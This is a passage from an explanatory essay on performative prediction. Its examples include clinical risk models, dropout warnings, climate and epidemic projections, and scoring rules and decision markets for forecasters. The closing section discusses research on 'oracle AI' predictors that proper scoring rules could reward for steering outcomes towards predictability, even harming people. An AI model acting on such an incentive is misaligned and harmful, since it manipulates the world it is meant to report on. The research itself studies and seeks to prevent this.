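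Woodford thinks a result of zero is little help to the bank, even if it is taken as a reason to carry on as before, because the bank may not know what rule it has been following. The bank could hardly expect a new board member to adopt a predecessor's opinions just to keep the response the same.

An indicator with an excellent record can also stop predicting well once the bank starts responding to it. Woodford considers a bank that can't see the source of inflation but can read the forecasts of someone who can. If the bank offsets all the predicted inflation, the accurate forecast is always zero. But a forecast that is always zero gives the bank nothing to act on, so inflation returns. As with the warehouse manager who orders only above 50%, there is no fixed point.

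These arguments don't show that an indicator with no apparent predictive power is useful, since a worthless one would give the same result. Woodford proposes working out what drives the indicator and how policy affects inflation, although economists may get that wrong too. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, examine one such relationship, the tendency of inflation to rise when the economy runs above its normal capacity. A central bank that tries to raise inflation whenever output is low will create the opposite pattern in the data. McLeay and Tenreyro discuss ways around this problem and present evidence that the relationship is robust in the United States.

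### How altered records mislead the next model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one model predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk to below average. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have taken away the care that kept these patients' risk low.

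Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed the problem as long as hospitals kept treating asthma the same way. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They had no easy way to find out what else the networks had learned.

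Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model, designed to be easy to read, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma was again associated with lower predicted risk, as were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with those conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

A doctor who edits a model by hand removes only the errors that they find surprising. The doctor must also guess how much risk the corrected model should assign to asthma, because the records include few asthmatic patients whom hospitals sent home.

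In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin argue that such models should forecast the outcome under each possible treatment, so that a doctor could see that an asthmatic patient does well in intensive care and badly at home. Zezulka and Genin make the same case for job training, citing Swiss records in which workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get the most effective courses, even though they stood to benefit most. These are the right forecasts to want, but no method can estimate them from records in which every patient of a certain kind received the same treatment.

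A model can also change its own future training data. Suppose it correctly identifies a patient as likely to die, and the doctors save that patient. The hospital's records now show that a patient with dangerous symptoms survived. If an engineer retrains the model on such records, it will rate those symptoms as less dangerous.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often the doctors acted and how well the treatment worked. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom a model correctly left unflagged. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost between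 9% and 39% of its specificity. If, for example, specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the number of false alarms per 900 survivors would rise from 180 to 360.

Using one model can also distort the data for another. When the simulated hospitals were already using a model to predict kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When they introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

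The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about doctors and treatments, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know these things in advance. They found no updating method that always preserved a model's performance, and concluded that hospitals may have to record how staff use each model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they advise developers to simulate the updating plan separately for each hospital.

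Retraining a model often helps when something other than the model caused the change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Over the next six years, retraining it twice a year raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Without retraining, it deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. Because the model ran only in a simulation, its predictions can't have changed anyone's care. Fybish and Susnjak call changes of this kind exogenous and those that a model causes endogenous. A hospital can't tell from a falling AUC alone which kind of change has occurred.

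Recent guidance therefore advises hospitals to investigate a drop in performance before retraining a model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that they decide in advance how large a drop should prompt changes, and that they find the precise cause before making any. After any change, they should repeat all the tests they ran before introducing the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the model, and a plan for returning to the previous version. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recommends continuing to check whether a model is clinically useful as well as accurate.

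This advice is sensible, but investigators can't find the cause if nobody recorded who saw the prediction and what they did next. *PRIME 2.0* lists new scanners, different patients and changes in clinical practice among the possible causes. Hospitals should also check whether the model is helping doctors prevent the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that this can also lower the model's AUC.

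### Withholding forecasts at random

The engineer could avoid much of this trouble by hiding the forecasts for 100 machines chosen at random. If the risk is 30% and the mechanics leave those machines alone, about 30 should fail. Comparing them with the other machines also shows whether the forecasts prevented any failures, which accuracy alone would not show. But with only 100 machines, chance could easily put the number of failures anywhere from 21 to 39, so the test would not reliably distinguish a risk of 30% from one of 25%.

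Even when the forecast is hidden, mechanics may inspect the 100 machines and repair 20 of them. If their choice is no better than chance, about 25 machines will fail, and the 30% forecast will again look slightly too high. The test still fairly measures the value of the forecasts, because the factory would have made those repairs without them. To check the 30% itself, the engineer would have to choose at random which machines get repaired.

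Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. That objection is strongest when doctors already know a treatment works. It is weaker when nobody knows whether the predictions help, or when a hospital can't treat everyone, since drawing lots may then be as fair as any other way of choosing whom to treat.

Public forecasts are harder to withhold. A health agency can't hide an epidemic forecast from a random half of the population. It could publish local forecasts in some towns and not others, but people read news from nearby towns and carry infections between them. An easier option for a company or hospital is to run a new model privately before anyone acts on it, as the warehouse planner did for 20 weeks. The results will be reliable at first but gradually become out of date.

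### Scoring short-range forecasts

If nobody can act on the forecasts within a day, the engineer can score them against the first day's failures. Assuming the risk is the same every day, a 30% chance of failing in a month means about a 1.2% chance of failing in a day. If the forecasts are right, about 12 of the 1,000 machines should fail before the mechanics start work.

This requires that people be unable to respond in time, which would not be true of the Maine lobster dealers, who could change their prices within days. It also requires that a model that is accurate over a day be accurate over a month, which it won't be if the machines tend to break down in their third week.

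An error in a forecast can be too small to detect at first and become large later. In the Ebola example, a doubling time of 20 days instead of 30 made the January total nearly four times as large. After the first week, the two totals would have differed by only about 8%, far less than the uncertainty in the case counts.

### Comparing students on either side of a threshold

A cut-off can sometimes replace a lottery. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9 to predict who would not graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list labelling each student green, yellow or red (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023).

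Students just on either side of the cut-off between yellow and red have almost the same risk but get different labels. Suppose that 20% of those just on the yellow side drop out. If the labels have no effect, slightly more should drop out just on the red side, perhaps 21%. If only 16% do, the red label has apparently prevented five dropouts for every 100 students. A researcher can add those five back and judge the original prediction against 21%.

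Perdomo, the lead author of the 2020 paper on performative prediction, later studied this system with Britton and other colleagues. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), they used nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. Their comparison suggested that the system might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

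Such uncertainty is common because only students close to the line are useful for the comparison. An 80% chance of detecting even an effect as large as the one in the invented example would require about 940 students on each side. The comparison is also valid only if nobody can nudge a student's score across the line and nothing else, such as a school's funding, changes there. It cannot be used to estimate the effect on the students at highest risk, who are far from any cut-off.

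*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the Wisconsin department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If the system had no effect, teachers may have ignored the warnings, or they may have tried to help in ways that didn't work. The graduation figures can't show which explanation is true, and the right remedy depends on the answer.

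Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools might not have needed individual predictions. They suggest that where inequality largely determines who drops out, the state could direct help just as well using students' schools and districts. They think this holds even if the individual predictions are very accurate and effective help exists. Comparing students on either side of the cut-off can't test this claim, because both groups have individual scores.

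### Rerunning a model with the conditions that occurred

Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they can't use a lottery or a cut-off. They can instead ask what an old model would have projected if its makers had known how emissions would change. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, ten of which matched the warming that followed.

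A climate projection can miss because the model was wrong about the climate or only because the modellers guessed emissions wrongly. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compared how much warming each of 17 models predicted for a given change in the Earth's energy balance, and 14 matched the observations. One well-known projection from 1988 overestimated warming largely because it assumed more methane and more CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) than the atmosphere went on to contain. An international treaty restricting CFCs accounts for part of the difference.

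Hausfather and colleagues adjusted the comparison without rerunning the old models. A modeller who still has the code can rerun the model with the real conditions, as Howerton and colleagues suggest doing for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. In the factory, the engineer would add the 500 repairs and get 175 expected failures, the same number that occurred.

That match would support the engineer's model but wouldn't prove that the risk was 30%. A risk of 25% without a repair and 10% with one also gives 175 failures, so the engineer needs separate evidence of how much a repair reduces the risk. Climate scientists have some such evidence from the physics of greenhouse gases, but epidemic modellers often have to guess how much people changed their behaviour. Because reviewers already know the outcome, they should choose the new inputs without checking which ones make the model look best, and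 change nothing else in the model.

### Scoring the scenario and the projection separately

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the conditions in the Hub's scenarios had occurred, and then how accurate the projections were when those conditions had occurred.

Howerton and colleagues counted an axis of a two-by-two design as successful if the actual value fell between the axis's two values, such as vaccination of 70% and 80% of people. They could check 19 of the 28 axes in the 14 published rounds, and 14 of those 19 were successful. This is encouraging, but success depends partly on how far apart the two values are. A range from 0% to 100% would always contain the actual value but would be useless to a health agency.

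New variants were the main reason the scenarios diverged from reality. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after such a variant became dominant and kept the scenarios closest to reality, which left only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

The weighted interval score rewards narrow ranges that contain the true value. By this measure, the combined projections did better than assuming that current numbers would continue, by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. Compared with the separate Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, the projections scored 41% worse for admissions and about twice as badly for deaths. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the projections, because most of them had to rely on older data.

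The projections correctly showed whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43% of the time, as often as the four-week forecasts did, compared with 33% for guessing. The projections identified only 24% of the increases, which are the periods when hospitals most need a warning.

Assessing scenarios and projections separately helps modellers find out what went wrong. Before the Delta wave of 2021, the scenarios included realistic values for how easily the variant spread, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a surprisingly fast loss of protection from vaccines and changes in behaviour after a quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, both the scenarios and the projections were good. But when Howerton and colleagues compared projections across scenarios, those from the most realistic scenarios were the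 most accurate in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so the Hub's less realistic scenarios sometimes produced better projections.

This method favours the projections in one respect, because reviewers choose the closest scenario after the event, whereas a forecaster must commit to one answer beforehand. Howerton and colleagues also lacked the data to check assumptions about social distancing and similar measures, which are among the conditions that an alarming projection from the Hub is most likely to change.

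The assessments also don't cover the difference between two scenarios, because at most one of the two can happen. A committee deciding whether to recommend a booster needs to know that difference. The Hub could have overestimated admissions in both scenarios by 50,000 and still got the difference exactly right.

### Judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to

In February 1997, forecasters warned of record flooding on the Red River in the northern United States. They predicted that the river would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. On 22 April it reached 54 feet and flooded the city and its neighbour, East Grand Forks, causing up to $2 billion of damage. Local, state and national officials blamed the forecast.

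Pielke and Conant (2003) disagree in *Best Practices in Prediction for Decision-Making*. Between 1982 and 1996, forecasts of the crest at Grand Forks were wrong by 10% on average, which is 4.9 feet on a forecast of 49 feet, so the 1997 error of five feet was ordinary. The failure was that neither the forecasters nor the officials understood how uncertain the forecast was or what that uncertainty meant for their decisions.

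If the errors followed a bell curve and were as likely to be too high as too low, an average error of 4.9 feet implies roughly a one in five chance of a crest above 54 feet. A one in five chance of losing $2 billion would justify a lot of extra sandbagging. The single figure of 49 feet gave officials little reason to build higher defences, though, as Pielke and Conant acknowledge, nobody can know whether they would have done so if they had seen the probability of a higher crest.

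Their opposite example is Parkfield, California, where scientists tried to predict earthquakes. They could not show that their predictions had any skill, but the project brought the scientists together with local officials and emergency managers, who ended up better prepared. The benefit came from measures such as stronger buildings, which protect people whenever an earthquake comes.

Judging a forecast by the decisions it led to doesn't avoid the problem of altered outcomes. The factory's 500 repairs cost $500,000. If the risk of failure was 30%, they prevented 125 failures that would have cost $625,000, for a gain of $125,000. But the engineer was trying to verify that 30% figure, and if the risk was 17.5%, the repairs prevented only about 63 failures and lost money. Randomly withholding forecasts helps here too, because the factory can then compare total costs with and without them.

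Judging models by the decisions they lead to can also change which one looks best. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates a fishery with striped bass, herring, and cormorants that eat the herring. The manager wants to protect the cormorants and catch plenty of fish, and has two simplified models. Model A accurately predicts the numbers of bass and cormorants. Model B predicts too many bass and too few cormorants. But the best policy according to Model A leads to a steady decline and achieves only 38% of the possible benefit, while the best policy according to Model B achieves nearly all of it.

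A simpler case with invented figures shows how this can happen. A lake's fish stock grows by 20 tonnes a year when there are 30 tonnes of fish, and by 30 tonnes a year when there are 50. One model correctly predicts growth of 20 tonnes at the lower level, but predicts only 19 at the higher level. A manager who trusts it keeps the stock at 30 tonnes, catches 20 tonnes a year and finds the forecast correct every time. Another model predicts 26 and 36 tonnes, both six tonnes too high. A manager who trusts that model keeps the stock at 50 tonnes and catches 30 tonnes a year. The second manager has worse forecasts but catches 50% more fish, because the second model is right about the level at which the stock grows faster.

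The first manager has no reason to suspect a mistake. Boettiger calls this a forecast trap because each accurate forecast makes the manager more confident that poor catches are the best the lake can produce.

Learning from experience can lead a manager to choose a model that forecasts better but gives a worse policy. In another simulation, Boettiger started with a manager who was 99% sure of the model that gave the better policy. Each year the manager compared both models' forecasts with the fish stock and updated that belief. The manager soon switched to the more accurate model and lost 58% of the value that the original model would have produced. With 42 models to choose from, the loss was 32%.

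Boettiger generated the data from a known model and says such examples can't show how common the trap is in practice. More accurate models probably lead to better decisions most of the time. Proper scoring rules guarantee that the true model would have the best expected score, but a real manager has only several imperfect models.

The best protection Boettiger offers is to consider a broader range of models. A manager can also test proposed catch limits in many simulated lakes, including some where the favourite model is wrong, and choose one that does reasonably well in most of them. Pielke and Conant describe a similar change in nuclear waste planning, where decision-makers moved from trying to predict thousands of years ahead to looking for designs that would be safe in many futures.

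## Paying forecasters whose forecasts guide decisions

So far, the planner has reported honestly. The company can't count on that if it pays the planner for accuracy and the manager chooses based on the forecast, because the planner can then earn more by steering the manager towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

Suppose the manager must order from one of two suppliers. The planner knows that supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25% chance. The manager asks the planner for both probabilities, orders from the supplier with the higher reported probability, and pays the planner $100 minus $100 times the squared error of the forecast for that supplier.

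If the planner tells the truth, the manager chooses A. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so the planner earns $75. If the planner instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B. The planner's honest 25% for B has an expected squared error of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

so the planner expects about $81. The lie earns the planner $6 and halves the company's chance of getting its stock on time.

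The false 20% forecast for A also goes undetected, because the company never orders from A, and a quarter of B's deliveries arrive on time, as forecast. Othman and Sandholm devised the original example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Boeken and colleagues adapted it to the Brier score.

The planner earns more by lying because the expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², depends on how unpredictable the outcome is and on the gap between the forecast *q* and the true chance *p*. The planner can reduce the first term by influencing which supplier the manager chooses, and would most like the manager to choose one who is certain to be late, because that term would then be zero.

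### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm considered a single forecaster and a manager who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule that ignores which outcomes the manager prefers can guarantee that the forecaster will reveal the best option and its true probability.

In the example, at least the forecast for the chosen supplier was true. Boeken and colleagues show that under the usual scoring rules, a forecaster may do best by misreporting even the forecast for the option that the manager takes. They assume that correct conditional forecasts exist but allow the manager to respond to them in almost any way.

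Suppose B is so cheap that the manager will choose it if its forecast chance of being on time is at least 20%, but the true chance is 10%. An honest planner expects to earn $75, because the manager chooses A. A planner who forecasts 20% for B expects $90. Getting the manager to choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, raises the planner's expected pay by $16, and the false forecast lowers it by only $1.

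### Paying for results

The company could ignore accuracy and pay the planner $100 if the stock arrives on time and nothing if it is late. The planner would then expect $50 from A and $25 from B, and would want the manager to choose A.

The planner would earn just as much by forecasting 90% and 10% as by forecasting the true 50% and 25%, since the manager chooses A either way. The false 90% could be expensive if the manager also uses the forecast to decide how much spare stock to keep, but it does no harm if the manager needs only a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert.

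Paying for results also requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome. That is easy enough for late deliveries, but a health agency would have to weigh deaths against school closures. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that some outcomes might change what the decision-maker values, or whether they can report those values honestly.

Boeken and colleagues improve on this method by adding a small payment for accuracy. This payment must always be less than the difference in expected results pay between any two options, which is $25 here. Suppose the company adds a payment of $20 minus $20 times the squared error. An honest planner expects $50 + $15 = $65, and one who steers the manager to B expects about $41. The planner now has a reason to report A's chance as exactly 50%, although nothing checks the figure for B.

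The company has to know the size of the gap before it knows the probabilities. If the suppliers might be as close as 50% and 49%, the guarantee holds only for an accuracy payment below $1, which may not persuade the planner to take much care. But the company loses very little by choosing the worse of two nearly identical suppliers, so it could reasonably pay more and accept the risk.

### Choosing at random now and then

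The planner can safely lie about A only because the manager then never orders from A. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) removes this protection by having the manager sometimes choose the less promising option. Whichever option is chosen, the manager divides the planner's payment by the probability that option had of being chosen.

Suppose the manager orders from the supplier with the higher forecast 90% of the time and from the other 10% of the time. If the manager favours A, the planner's expected pay is

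0.9 × (pay for A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (pay for B ÷ 0.1) = pay for A + pay for B

The chances cancel out, so the planner gains nothing by changing which supplier the manager favours. An honest planner expects about $156, while one who reports 20% for A expects about $147.

In return, the company uses the worse supplier for one order in ten, which lowers its on-time rate from 50% to 47.5%. Doing this less often would make the payments more extreme. The largest possible payment for the supplier less likely to be chosen is $1,000 if its chance is 10%, and $10,000 if its chance is 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can't avoid this trade-off. To reward honesty about every option, the decision-maker must give every option some chance, and the worst-case loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision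 Rules*, describes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party, who would presumably charge a fee.

The forecaster must also believe that the decision-maker will go through with it. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option. A hospital would rightly hesitate to give one patient in ten a treatment it believed to be worse just to give its forecasters an incentive to report honestly.

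### Estimating the error from repeated cases

Another remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to charge the forecaster only for the part of the score that measures error, (*q* − *p*)². The manager doesn't know *p*, but can estimate it if the same forecast covers many deliveries.

Suppose the planner forecasts 50% and 12 of 20 deliveries arrive on time. The observed share is 60%, so the squared gap is 0.01. Chance alone would produce some gap, so the manager subtracts an estimate of the average squared gap due to chance, 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.013. The result is about −0.003, effectively no error. If the planner had forecast 20%, the estimated error would have been 0.147.

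An estimate from a few deliveries may be far from the truth, but the errors cancel out on average. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast therefore has the best expected score, even with only two cases for each option. A planner who dislikes risk may still object to such erratic pay, and the method can't score a one-off decision such as a lockdown.

It also removes the reward for steering but adds no penalty. A planner who gives a falsely poor forecast for A and an honest one for B has no measurable error, just like a planner who is honest about both. The manager would still have to order from A occasionally to catch the lie.

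### A contest between forecasters

Hudson's solution is to hire a second planner and pay each one their own accuracy score minus the other's. If the manager moves to a more predictable supplier, both planners' scores improve, so neither is paid more.

In one version, the manager believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each supplier. If one planner lies and says 20% for A while the other honestly says 50%, the manager still chooses A, and the liar expects to lose $9 to the honest planner. If both say 20%, the manager chooses B and neither planner wins anything. But either planner could then win $9 by switching to 50%, because the manager would choose A. A planner who exaggerates and says 90% for B gets the manager to choose B, but expects to lose about $42 to a rival who says 25%.

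Hudson proves that, whenever neither planner could do better by changing only their own forecasts, the manager takes the best option and has a true forecast for it. Among scoring rules that ignore the manager's preferences, only this kind of contest can guarantee this. With a long list of options, the manager can ask about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, so 1,024 options take ten comparisons.

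Two honest planners expect to win nothing from each other, so the company also has to pay them a fixed fee. Because one planner's win is the other's loss, they can't gain as a pair by colluding. A bribe from supplier B could still corrupt both.

A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes the planners know the same true probabilities. Suppose the second planner mistakenly believes that A has a 45% chance and B 48%, and the first planner knows this. If the first planner honestly reports 50% for A and 25% for B, the manager chooses A and the first planner expects to win 25 cents. If the first planner reports 40% for A instead, the manager chooses B because of the second planner's 48% forecast for it, and the first planner expects to win $5.29. The first planner again earns more by steering the manager, this time towards the option about which the second planner is most mistaken.

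Hudson also tested the contest on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained only for accuracy became very good at predicting the result of whichever action the simulated decision-maker took. Their predictions across all the actions improved at first but then got sharply worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained in a contest kept improving on every measure. In one version, the two rival forecasts came from a single network with different parts randomly switched off, so they disagreed somewhat, but much less than two experts with different private information would.

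### Markets that choose between policies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. A company could run one market on its future share price if the chief executive stays and another if the chief executive leaves. It would compare the two prices, decide, and refund all trades in the market whose condition was not met. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

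Traders can have the same reason as the planner to mislead. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays for improving on the previous forecast, so if the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's figure.

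A different objection applies even when every trader is honest. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that conditional prices can reflect the reasons for a decision instead of its effects. In Dynomight's example, traders think that firing Elon Musk would slightly help Tesla's share price, but they have heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin Musk. If the chair fired Musk, the rumour would look true, and traders would expect further actions that hurt the company. The price conditional on firing would therefore be low, even though the firing itself would help. The planner's conditional forecasts failed in the same way when the manager had private news of a strike. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general argument in 2015, using an imaginary US election.

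Letting the market make the decision is meant to keep private motives out of it, but it can lead traders to pay more for the worse option. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and contracts on the other are refunded. Traders should pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads, because if someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

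Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. An announcement about coin B was due 24 hours before the close, and traders did bid B well above A. Hanson accepts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that such prices are biased, but says this happens only when information arrives after traders set the prices and before the decision is made. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight's second version no longer gives that reassurance. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a one in 30 chance that the organisers reveal what coin B is. In about 100 of 200 such markets, the market closes first and the organisers flip B, which lands heads 59 times. In the other 100, the organisers reveal the coin first. B is the heads coin in 59 of these and pays out, and traders get refunds in the other 41. B therefore pays in 118 of 159 flips and is worth about 74 cents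 until the market closes or the coin is revealed.

Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But by the same calculation, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would be worth 62 cents, so the market could choose it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Hanson advises avoiding that sequence. He says people with inside information should be allowed to trade, the organisers should announce the moment of decision, and anyone unsure when to decide should include "wait" among the options. A company that controls its own timetable could probably do this. It would be harder for a government, because its ministers may know things they can't reveal through trading.

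In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted, which does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but concedes that estimates of what happens with it may still be biased. A reader objected that even good estimates of what happens without a proposal require a market that counts only the random rejections. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare, but supports this only with hypothetical cases and wants laboratory experiments to find out which designs work.

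Dynomight proves that changing the payouts can't fix the problem as long as a low price cancels the contracts. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the contracts stand but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They would make the same bids, so the price can't show which of them is right. Making the decision at random would show this, but only if the decision-makers agree to it. In the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, one reader who worries that Apple will sue points out that they can't make Apple decide by lottery.

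### Forecasts that maximise a score, and AI predictors

As with the student's exam prediction, a false forecast can score better than the correct one even when the forecast isn't used to choose between options. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 40% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. The correct forecast is about 67%, with an expected Brier score of 0.22. Publishing 100% raises the chance of failure to 80% but improves the expected score to 0.20, the best possible, so an analyst paid for accuracy does best by publishing the false forecast.

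Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine how far such a forecaster will depart from a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, their bound implies that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is at most half the steepness of the response. The bank example reaches this limit, since the steepness is 0.4 and the error is 20 percentage points. They also prove that, for a broad class of smooth responses drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

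For two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which grows with the forecast's influence.

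Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, using 948 randomly generated responses. They measured the distance between two forecasts as the square root of the summed squared differences. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities, roughly the distance produced by being seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These results show that large errors are possible, but the responses were all straight-line formulas, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in a real market or election.

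Hudson, like Oesterheld and colleagues, is concerned with "oracle AI", a proposal to make powerful AI safer by having it only answer questions or make predictions instead of pursuing goals of its own. If the system's predictions affect the world, training it with a proper scoring rule, which seems a natural choice, could reward it for making the world more predictable. Hudson gives the extreme case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

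Training on past data doesn't directly reward a system for influencing outcomes, because its predictions can't change the past. Hudson lists several ways a system might come to do so anyway. It might search for the prediction that will score best, or developers might keep the systems with the best records without noticing that some had influenced the outcomes. A system trained on history might also start to exploit its influence once people act on its predictions. The evidence so far comes from proofs and small simulations, which establish that the incentive exists but not that any particular AI system would act on it.

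Oesterheld and colleagues suggest methods such as repeated retraining, which under suitable conditions reach a fixed point without searching for the one that would score best. This removes the forecaster's incentive to steer the outcome, but these methods could still settle on 90% in the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each prove correct.
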